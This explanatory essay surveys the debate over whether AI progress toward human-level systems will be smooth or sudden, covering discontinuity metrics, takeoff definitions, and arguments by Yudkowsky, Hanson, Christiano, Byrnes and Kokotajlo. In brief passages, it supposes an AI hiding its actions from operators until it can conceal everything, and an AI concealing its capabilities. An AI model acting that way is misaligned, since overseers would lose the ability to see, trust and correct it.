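# Will AI progress be smooth or sudden, and is intelligence too complex to build?

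## What smooth and discontinuous progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can improve in small steps, with each system a little better than the last, or in leaps that leave earlier systems far behind. Researchers disagree about which pattern will lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, and which will hold afterwards. Some scientists and philosophers think that intelligence is too complex to engineer at all. Many authors use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually to mean human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

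Whether progress is smooth or sudden matters for safety. If each new system is only slightly more capable than those already in use, people can deal with faults as they come up and use the existing systems to monitor the new one. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an essay defending the smooth view, compares a failure under those conditions to a bad product launch. After a sudden leap, nobody has had practice with similar systems, and developers have to get the new system's aims right on the first attempt.

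The debate goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opened a 2013 technical report with the passage. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued online over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, later published the exchange as a book. Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually and to be spread over many parties. A writer at Econlib (2013) agreed with him about how AI would arrive but was surprised that he found superintelligence plausible at all, so the two questions can be separated. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted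 takeoffs by their length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side with new arguments, which the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as the passing of the "gradualist torch". Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds the real thing.

### Sizing a jump in years

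The research group AI Impacts has the most explicit definition of a sudden advance. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and a new machine raises it by 30 at once, the size of the discontinuity is 15 years.

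Some time has usually passed since the previous record, and the researchers subtract it from the years of progress that the gain represents at the past rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record of 600 units set five years ago, a past rate of 2 units a year, and a new device that reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Somewhat surprisingly, a measure that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend in a single day has no discontinuity by this method.

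*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, calls a jump moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It also calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. The best-known jump in computer chess, in 2007, equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress, which is visible on a graph but too small to count as moderate.

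Discontinuities are measured in years of past progress, so a fast-moving field needs a much bigger jump to produce one of a given size. If a measure normally doubles every year, a 32-fold gain in one year is five years' progress, or a four-year discontinuity after subtracting the year that passed. A ten-year discontinuity would require a 2,048-fold gain in one year. On a nearly flat trend, a modest improvement can count as centuries of progress, and on a completely flat one the discontinuity has no finite size. For example, the first Xootr scooter raised the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts treats such beginnings separately because every measure that starts at zero has one.

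Whether progress counts as discontinuous also depends on which trend the researcher fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead if it had been growing hyperbolically, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. AI Impacts used Royal Navy battleships as a stand-in for the earlier record of ship size.

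A single event can move several measures by different amounts. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosive effect, though the evidence was weak. The Eiffel Tower was some 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure then standing. The second trend was steeper because two churches of the 1870s had raised the record among standing structures, though both were shorter than the all-time record. Anyone who says that AI progress is discontinuous therefore needs to say which measure and trend they mean.

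### Speed and continuity

Technologies can improve quickly or slowly, and smoothly or abruptly, and all four combinations occur. Rifles improved slowly and smoothly. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* describes them as getting slightly better each decade, yet still giving the countries able to make them a large military advantage. The height of the tallest structure ever built increased slowly overall but in sudden leaps, with very long periods of little or no progress between them. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, improved quickly and abruptly in the late 1980s. In 1986, the highest temperature at which any of them worked jumped by the equivalent of 26 years of progress at previous rates, and in 1987 it jumped by 140 years' worth. The yearly rate of improvement also rose more than tenfold.

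Progress can be both fast and smooth, and this combination causes the most trouble in arguments about AI. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making program, produced crude black-and-white faces. By late 2018 their faces were nearly photorealistic. According to the same essay, no project ever leapt far ahead of the others; each made minor improvements on the last and used more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

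People use "slow" and "fast" to describe both how long a takeoff lasts and whether it is continuous. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration: a slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano used "slow" for a takeoff that accelerates continuously, so a three-year takeoff could be moderate in Bostrom's terms and slow in Christiano's. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects competing definitions because people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff often turned out, when questioned, to mean something else.

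The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that a smooth takeoff would probably come sooner than a sharp one, because AI would help develop better AI along the way instead of only near the end. A reply to the post distinguishes how long a takeoff lasts from when it starts. For example, superintelligence might need a training run of 10^34 floating-point operations (FLOP, a unit of compute), and the first AI able to transform the economy might need 3 × 10^33. Both may be far off, but developers who are scaling up quickly could cross the roughly threefold gap between them in a year, with no break in any trend.

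"Continuous takeoff" avoids the word "slow", but some writers think it is a bad name too, because in mathematics a continuous curve can be impossible to predict. An S-shaped curve has no breaks, yet it is hard to tell from its early points where it will bend. A staircase with equal steps is discontinuous at every step, but its next step is easy to predict. AI progress is also always discontinuous when seen closely enough, because models come out one at a time. These writers would rather ask whether future progress will resemble past progress, and would call it "regular" or "irregular". AI Impacts' definition is already close to that, since it compares an advance with its past trend and does not require an unbroken line.

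### Christiano's economic marker

Christiano proposed a test that uses world output, so it doesn't require measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year.

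History has few exceptions to this pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examines estimates of gross world product for any doubling that came without an earlier one at most four times as long. It reports one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without ever having doubled in 4,000, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, so it was slow by Christiano's test.

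*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out a weakness in the test. AI could improve steadily for years while it remains too small a part of the economy to show up in total output. Christiano answered with a simple model in which people produce 1 unit of output a year and AI is a perfect substitute for them, so total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, and the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 of a unit. Over those four years the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff just barely counts as slow.

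If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth of a unit, and it carries the total from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before that, the total grew by about an eighth. This takeoff is fast by the economic test, although AI output followed the same exponential curve throughout. The test therefore measures speed as well as smoothness. Christiano expected the real economy to differ from the model, partly because people and AI produce more together than they would separately, which would slow the takeoff. He also granted that the takeoff might be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how one values AI research relative to other mental work.

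### How developers train AI models and how researchers measure them

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, which developers train in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. OpenAI used trillions of tokens to pretrain one of its openly released models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining and that other techniques mostly harness it.

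In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for successful answers or actions. A reasoning model is one that has learned, largely in this way, to work through a problem at length before answering. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 by pretraining followed by reinforcement learning over many thousands of steps. The boundary between reasoning models and others is blurry. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that developers adopted heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more compute when answering within the same few months, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with a change in the trend.

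The basic measure of pretraining is loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its error there is −ln *p*, and the loss is the average of these errors. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely options. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so some papers call it "log-perplexity". A lower loss is better, and a fall of 0.1 means that the model gives the right token about 10 percent more probability on average. Losses are comparable only on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI figures for 13 models, all measured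 on one fixed set of data from the company's own code.

Loss says little about what a model can do for anyone, so researchers also use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score, usually the percentage correct. Scores stop at 0 and 100, and this bends the curve. A common statistical model makes the expected score equal to

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and *a* its steepness. Let capability rise in equal steps, from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above. With *a* = 1 the score goes from 27 to 50 to 73 percent. With *a* = 3 it goes from 5 to 50 to 95. The same steady improvement looks gradual on one benchmark and like a breakthrough on the other.

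The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this formula in reverse. It estimates a single capability number for each model from many models' scores on many benchmarks, which puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at about 159. As with IQ, the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions, so a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75. Equal gaps on the index represent equal gains in ability only if the formula is right for every benchmark, which is a strong assumption.

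A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The evaluation group METR records how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, often 50 percent. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025 with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. That is how long a person would need for such a task; the model may finish much sooner. Because horizons are measured in hours, they can keep doubling, while a capability index may rise by a similar number of points with each doubling. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate stays near zero for years and then rises steeply when plotted on an ordinary axis, but it forms a straight line on a logarithmic one.

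## Arguments for and against a sudden jump

Most of the arguments about a sudden jump are older than today's language models, and they rest more on evolution, nuclear physics and the economics of invention than on benchmark scores. In 2018 Katja Grace of AI Impacts began collecting the reasons people had given for expecting a discontinuity near human-level AI. The list has eleven entries, some variants of one another. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace did not find any of them very compelling, but suspected that the list was missing something because many people who had thought about the question gave a sudden takeoff a substantial probability. Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on the same day.

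### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can jump is that it seems to have done so once. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay from the debate with Hanson, he called human brains "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains, although the two species share about 95 percent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. Brain size alone does not explain the difference. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but the first increase produced only a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second was followed by mathematics and spacecraft.

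In a line-by-line reply to Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that AI could gain many abilities suddenly. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it favoured early humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, yet the resulting brains could also design nuclear plants. He concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must bring a great many abilities at once, and that AI developers could stumble on a similar one.

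In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, called this kind of sudden generalisation the "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI system will begin to apply its abilities far outside its training, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained for them, much as people reached the moon without having evolved to build rockets. He also expects that the methods developers use to shape the system's aims will not carry over as well as its abilities. The argument would be weaker if skill in untrained fields kept rising gradually, in step with skill in trained ones.

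Christiano replies that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for doing science or accumulating culture, except where this happened to help them reproduce. A trait that isn't under selection can change abruptly when it starts to matter. Engineers work directly on making AI useful, so they should be quick to find any easy change that makes it much more useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs ever better products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one much earlier.

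The argument here depends on whether engineers would find the change early. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an online discussion of Christiano's reply, one participant thought simple improvements to chimpanzees probably existed, and asked why human designers should be expected to miss them. Another leaned slightly towards the view that a process aimed directly at civilisation would have reached it about as abruptly as evolution did. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Yudkowsky grants that progress should look somewhat different when people are trying to build general intelligence, but complains that Christiano never worked out how different and went back to assuming smooth progress.

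Hanson, as Muehlhauser summarizes him, instead attributes humans' advantage over other primates mainly to sharing culture. On this view, sharing culture plausibly has a threshold, which a small difference between brains could have been enough to cross. AI Impacts also doubts that individual humans, as opposed to groups of humans with language, are vastly more intelligent than apes. If that is right, the human example is evidence about how shared knowledge grows, but only weak evidence of how much a better design would improve a single machine.

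Language models are some evidence for Christiano's side. Unlike chimpanzees, which are useful in almost no field, they are useful in many, even though they still cannot found and run a large company unaided. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that such systems have a shallow generality from absorbing patterns in enormous amounts of data, and that deep generality could still arrive suddenly.

### A missing insight

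Yudkowsky expects human-level AI to depend on discoveries, much as the Wright brothers succeeded by working out how to fly rather than by quadrupling the wingspan of a machine that couldn't. He cites AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go although most of its components were already familiar. In the extreme version of this view, which AI Impacts calls "one algorithm", intelligence is so simple that a few steps might be enough to discover it, and each would be a huge advance. One reason to think intelligence is simple is that evolution found it relatively quickly. But if deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, already is the algorithm, what remains is mostly adding hardware, and progress could be smooth.

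Hanson objected on a mailing list in 1998 that progress in AI depends on many small insights. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most of it, he argued, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI programming as the experts, which was plainly false. Yudkowsky (1998) answered with a finding from genetics that the sizes of the mutations behind adaptation fit an exponential distribution. This suggests that a few large changes contributed to evolution, along with many small ones.

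Language models now provide a better test than either man had. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examined whether better training methods came from a few large innovations or many small ones. An earlier estimate had put the combined gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, meaning that developers could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the compute. In the paper's results, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews, most of the gain came from a handful of changes. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models.

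The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute. At 10^17 FLOP it needs 28 times as much, and at the scale of the original 2017 models about 91 times, by extrapolation. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as training compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold.

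So Yudkowsky seems to be right that a few insights account for most of the progress, at least in pretraining loss. But the benefit of the biggest one, the Transformer, grew gradually as developers added compute. A later discovery could have caused a more sudden jump. Forethought estimates that if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a bad implementation might have beaten the LSTM by a factor of 100. However, such a long delay is less likely because an advantage that large is hard to overlook.

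### Self-improvement and the nuclear pile

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not strictly predict a discontinuity because, as AI Impacts notes, each step in such a feedback loop is only a little faster than the last. Yudkowsky still expects an abrupt change because feedback loops can have a threshold. The standard example is the first nuclear reactor.

In a pile of uranium, a splitting atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. After *n* generations, a burst of neutrons is *k*^*n* times its original size. With *k* = 0.999, it shrinks to 37 percent of that size in 1,000 generations and to almost nothing in 10,000. With *k* = 1.001, it grows 2.7-fold in 1,000 generations and about 22,000-fold in 10,000. A physicist raises *k* smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001 by adding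 bricks or pulling out a control rod.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how this went in practice. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. The neutron multiplication factor had reached 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down. If the factor had risen another 0.65 percent, the reaction would have been explosive.

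For AI, the counterpart of *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In *Hard Takeoff*, another essay from the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky placed the threshold at the point where an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the underlying question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He argued that past rates of progress are a poor guide here because they reflect the speed of human thought. Minds running a million times faster would experience the equivalent of the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours, and it would be odd if they still needed a year and a half to double the density of transistors on a chip.

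Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term recursive self-improvement for the whole range, from people doing almost all of the research to AI doing most of it. Research speeds up gradually if AI takes over the work in small steps. Yudkowsky replies that this is "not how simple continuous toy models" of self-improvement behave, and that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

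*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* finds a more basic fault in the analogy, which is that researchers keep their discoveries, while a pile below the threshold dies down because it loses neutrons. Even a person of ordinary ability who could edit their own brain would eventually make progress. Suppose the first breakthrough takes a year and adds one IQ point. The second might take longer, because the easy discoveries are gone, or less time, because the researcher is now smarter. An intelligence explosion requires the second effect to be stronger, and a later section covers growth models built to estimate whether it is.

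Someone who knows the physics can also see the threshold coming, as Fermi did. A pile with *k* below 1 and a steady trickle of outside neutrons settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but worry that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium. The analogy holds only if AI contributes little to research until shortly before it can do all of it. If AI did a large and growing share of the work for years, and research sped up in proportion, that would count heavily against the analogy.

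### Stored-up hardware

Suppose that human-level AI needs an algorithm that takes decades to find. Computers keep improving in the meantime, so when the algorithm arrives, the hardware is far better than it needs to be. Researchers call this unused capacity a hardware overhang. Developers can use it to immediately run a huge number of copies, or a few very fast ones. A longer search for the algorithm would therefore make the eventual takeoff more sudden.

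Two entries on Grace's list are versions of this. One is that copying a finished system costs very little. The other is that searching for a design takes more compute than training one, and training takes more than running the result, so anyone with enough compute for the search has enough to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts thinks both rest on a confusion. When a programmer releases a better audio player, it can also spread to millions of machines, but each copy replaces a slightly worse audio player, so cheap copying can make an existing jump bigger but can't create one.

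The overhang argument depends on the available machines not already running AI that is nearly as good, and on their being idle or doing much less valuable work. If extra hardware is a cheap way to improve AI, developers should already be using a great deal of it by the time they get near human level. The overhang is smaller when the largest training runs take up much of the available computing power than when researchers work on desktop machines, unless a new algorithm gets far more out of the same chips.

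### Slightly worse versions and unclaimed gains

Christiano's main argument for smoothness is that a slightly worse version of a valuable thing is usually easier to make and usually almost as valuable, so if many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first. He also argues that if a developer can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that could only transform the world, because it would earn enormous profits during those six months.

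Yudkowsky disputes the second premise, arguing that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent. He says that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no earlier company had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Smooth technological inputs may give smooth results in a mature manufacturing industry, but he sees no reason to think AI is like that.

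Christiano explains cases like AlphaGo by saying that too few people cared about the problem beforehand. Little money had gone into computer Go, so the available gains remained until one well-funded team made them all. He expects far fewer such surprises with hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars going into AI. Grace's list applies similar reasoning to AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned several games. AlphaZero may have been a discontinuity in playing many games with one system, but AI Impacts had not checked whether anyone had previously tried to improve on that measure.

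This makes Christiano's view easier to refute than most in the debate. A large jump on a measure that many well-funded companies were already competing to improve would be strong evidence against it, but a jump in a neglected area would not.

### Thresholds in the world

A machine's abilities could grow smoothly and still have sudden effects, just as a boat that gets a little better each year can one day reach the next island. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that wants to hide its actions from its operators. It has reason to wait while it can hide only 95 percent of what it does, but reason to act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability can completely change its behaviour.

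AI Impacts answers the boat argument with economics. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, and current guns reached only 100, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. When they succeeded, bullet speed would jump, but buyers would pay so much more that value for money would hardly change. This reasoning assumes that people can see the threshold coming and profit from crossing it. It seems less suited to Yudkowsky's case, where the AI has the most to gain and the operators don't know there is anything to look for.

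Three other entries on the list concern the replacement of people:

- *Human competition.* Machines that go from slightly worse than people to slightly better might abruptly become much more valuable. But people vary widely in skill, and a machine overtakes them at different times in different tasks.
- *Uneven skills.* A self-driving car that is safe enough in every situation may by then be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Partial automation often removes such jumps, because drivers already use computers to navigate, but some abilities, such as a computer's speed, are hard to lend to a person.
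- *Starting high.* The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, so perhaps the first human-level AI will start high on something important. AI Impacts replies that anything important enough would also show up in a broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

### Smooth only in hindsight

Yudkowsky expects that someone will be able to draw a smooth curve through the history of AI, but he thinks the curve will be of little use. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Historians later identify the right measure and find that the growth rate was constant.

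Similarly, OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued the existing trend on a standard measure of how well models predict text. The writer Gwern objected that no one could have known from such scores alone that a model at 0.80 would be useful and one at 0.90 largely useless. Yudkowsky compared gradualists' use of these curves to a shell game, in which they keep switching between the smooth trend and the abilities that matter.

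Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark in current use, and he invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. Yudkowsky answered that regulation and slow adoption keep AI's economic effects small until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission. An AI might also conceal how capable it is. In either case, the public measures would show no sudden change until very late.

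Christiano has the stronger argument on method, since a view that fits every smooth curve gains no support from any of them. Yudkowsky is still right on the narrower point that a smooth curve helps with planning only if someone knows beforehand where on the curve the dangerous abilities lie. The two found it hard even to state a disagreement that events could settle before the end, and it took them months to arrive at a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

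### Many modules and much content

Hanson's case for gradual progress rests on his view that human brains contain many separate parts, or modules, and that many of them contribute to each task. That would explain, without any single faculty of general intelligence, why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It also fits his observation that people are bad at most mental tasks that did not matter to their ancestors. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he extends the view to insects, whose intelligence he sees largely as the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. If he is right, a project trying to overtake the world would have to improve hundreds of things, which no single idea could do.

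Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, adds that one AI racing past everyone would require three features that are each rare among technologies: advancing in big lumps, improving abilities very broadly, and remaining secret within one project for a long time. The scenario also requires further assumptions about the AI's aims and its owners' inattention. He puts its probability well below 1 percent. Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the features are largely independent. If intelligence did have a simple core, the same discovery could both produce a large advance and improve abilities broadly.

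The history of language models counts against Hanson's argument about modules. Developers trained one kind of network on one kind of task, rather than building separate components for grammar, chemistry and programming, and many abilities improved together. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson's argument about content held up better, since these networks need trillions of words of accumulated human knowledge.

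### A brain-like design

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks most of this evidence concerns the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different design, closer to the human brain, which he thinks has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the cortex fit into a small genome, yet that single design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

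Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like design does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. That might take two years or no time at all. He argues that language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but that this may make it hard for them to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with games. Most of the difficulty would come before it could do any useful intellectual work that language models can't, and whatever got it that far would also take it well past human level. He also thinks that training might need only about one gaming graphics chip.

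The jump Byrnes describes does not depend on self-improvement. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. Many people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think the difficulty will rise steeply but that AIs doing research will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty itself to be low once somebody has the right design.

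Byrnes replies to Christiano that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that keeps an already impressive system short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. One candidate is efficiency, since the first versions of a new design might need a thousand times more compute than the final one. Companies with large data centres would run them anyway, perhaps in combination with language models. Evolution built the brain through small changes that each had to be useful, which suggests that partial versions can work. Byrnes would answer that even if they work, existing AI may be better at everything they do.

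*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, looks for evidence in the record of language models. A recent training program, nanochat, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes's rough guess is that this 600-fold saving might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 2.5-fold from tuning the program to the equipment and only 5-fold from better learning algorithms. The small gain from algorithms could mean that researchers get close to the limit of a method soon after they find it. If so, a new method might also mature quickly, though Byrnes does not regard this as strong evidence.

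*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that a new design need not cause a jump. As long as language models keep improving with scale, companies have little reason to risk money on a replacement. If the models stop improving, companies will try the alternatives they already know of, and progress will resume from about where it left off at about the same rate. But Alexander also notes that a new design could have enormous computing power almost at once, because companies have already built the data centres. If the design needed as little computing power as the one Byrnes imagines, this would be the kind of hardware overhang that produces a jump.

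Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive many years after they first became possible, though he offers Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as exceptions. He also doubts that language models will ever write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If they did, he would lose his main reason for expecting a different design to come first.

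## The analogy with flight and other machines that copy nature

Byrnes looks to the brain for a design simple enough to copy. Many other people think nobody will match the brain soon, because it is intricate, poorly understood and very efficient. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that these features are almost no evidence about how hard AI is to build, since birds have them too and people still built aeroplanes. The essay covers whether and when engineers can succeed, but leaves open how smooth the progress will be.

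### Why a complex brain may prove little

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, begins with an imaginary debate. One speaker says that brains are giant neural networks, so a large enough artificial network should be able to match them. The other answers that real neurons seem to learn by different rules, contain chemistry that artificial ones lack, and can take on new jobs after an injury. Kokotajlo then moves the debate to the late 1800s, where the objections are that birds flap while the planned machines have propellers and fixed wings, that birds may respond by instinct to tiny eddies between their feathers, and that they can grow new feathers. People went on to build aeroplanes despite these differences.

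The main argument is a thought experiment in which a very simple network could do everything a human brain does, as long as it was ten times larger and trained for ten times as long. Kokotajlo thinks human brains would look the same in that world. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, so natural selection would favour any trick that saved neurons. It would also favour built-in instincts, since an animal with a childhood ten times as long would probably be eaten before it could breed. Evolution could find these tricks easily, because it was testing millions of animals over millions of generations anyway. Some of the brain's complexity may not even contribute to its ability. Many instincts may exist to steer the brain, since an animal that learned everything from scratch could be very clever and have no interest in reproducing.

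Bayes' rule makes the reasoning exact:

odds that AI is hard, after seeing the brain = odds before × P(complex brain if AI is hard) / P(complex brain if AI is easy).

If evolution produces complex brains either way, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds barely change. Even someone who thinks a complex brain was certain in the first case and 80 percent likely in the second should multiply the odds by only 1.25.

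This argument doesn't answer every objection from biology. Kokotajlo says that a critic who points to some property of the brain must show both that AI needs it and that developers won't work out how to supply it soon after they have big enough networks and enough training. His example is the ability to learn from little data. Pointing out that people need far fewer examples than AI systems isn't enough, because aeroplanes work fine even though a bird that used energy as wastefully would soon die. A critic would do better to argue that an AI running a company must learn from few examples, since the world changes quickly and mistakes are expensive, and that decades of research have not closed the gap with people and larger networks close it too slowly.

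Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but does not accept it. He had not checked all its claims, and he suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally good argument from birds' energy efficiency or their control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need birds' efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it looked.

### What happened with flight

People still misunderstood basic facts about birds when the first aeroplanes flew. An article that Kokotajlo quotes describes observers who watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon and guessed that the birds "must be sucking some mysterious essence of upness from the air". Few seem to have realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. Even now nobody has a complete theory of flapping flight.

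Well-informed people also thought that flight was a long way off. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that a machine able to carry one person from place to place would require a new metal or a new force. That year Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew on December 17, 1903. Other people had announced decades too early that flight was about to arrive.

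The Wrights' first gliders produced much less lift than published figures had led them to expect, so in late 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of some 200 small model wings. Kokotajlo had heard the invention of flight told as a story of insight and patient experiment, but he suspected that engines mattered more. He guessed that people would have learned to fly at about the time engines could deliver as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. He then looked up the Wrights' engine, which was close to that level, and had an assistant collect figures for other engines. Engines' power per unit of weight rose over the 19th century and matched that of bird muscle around the time of the first flights.

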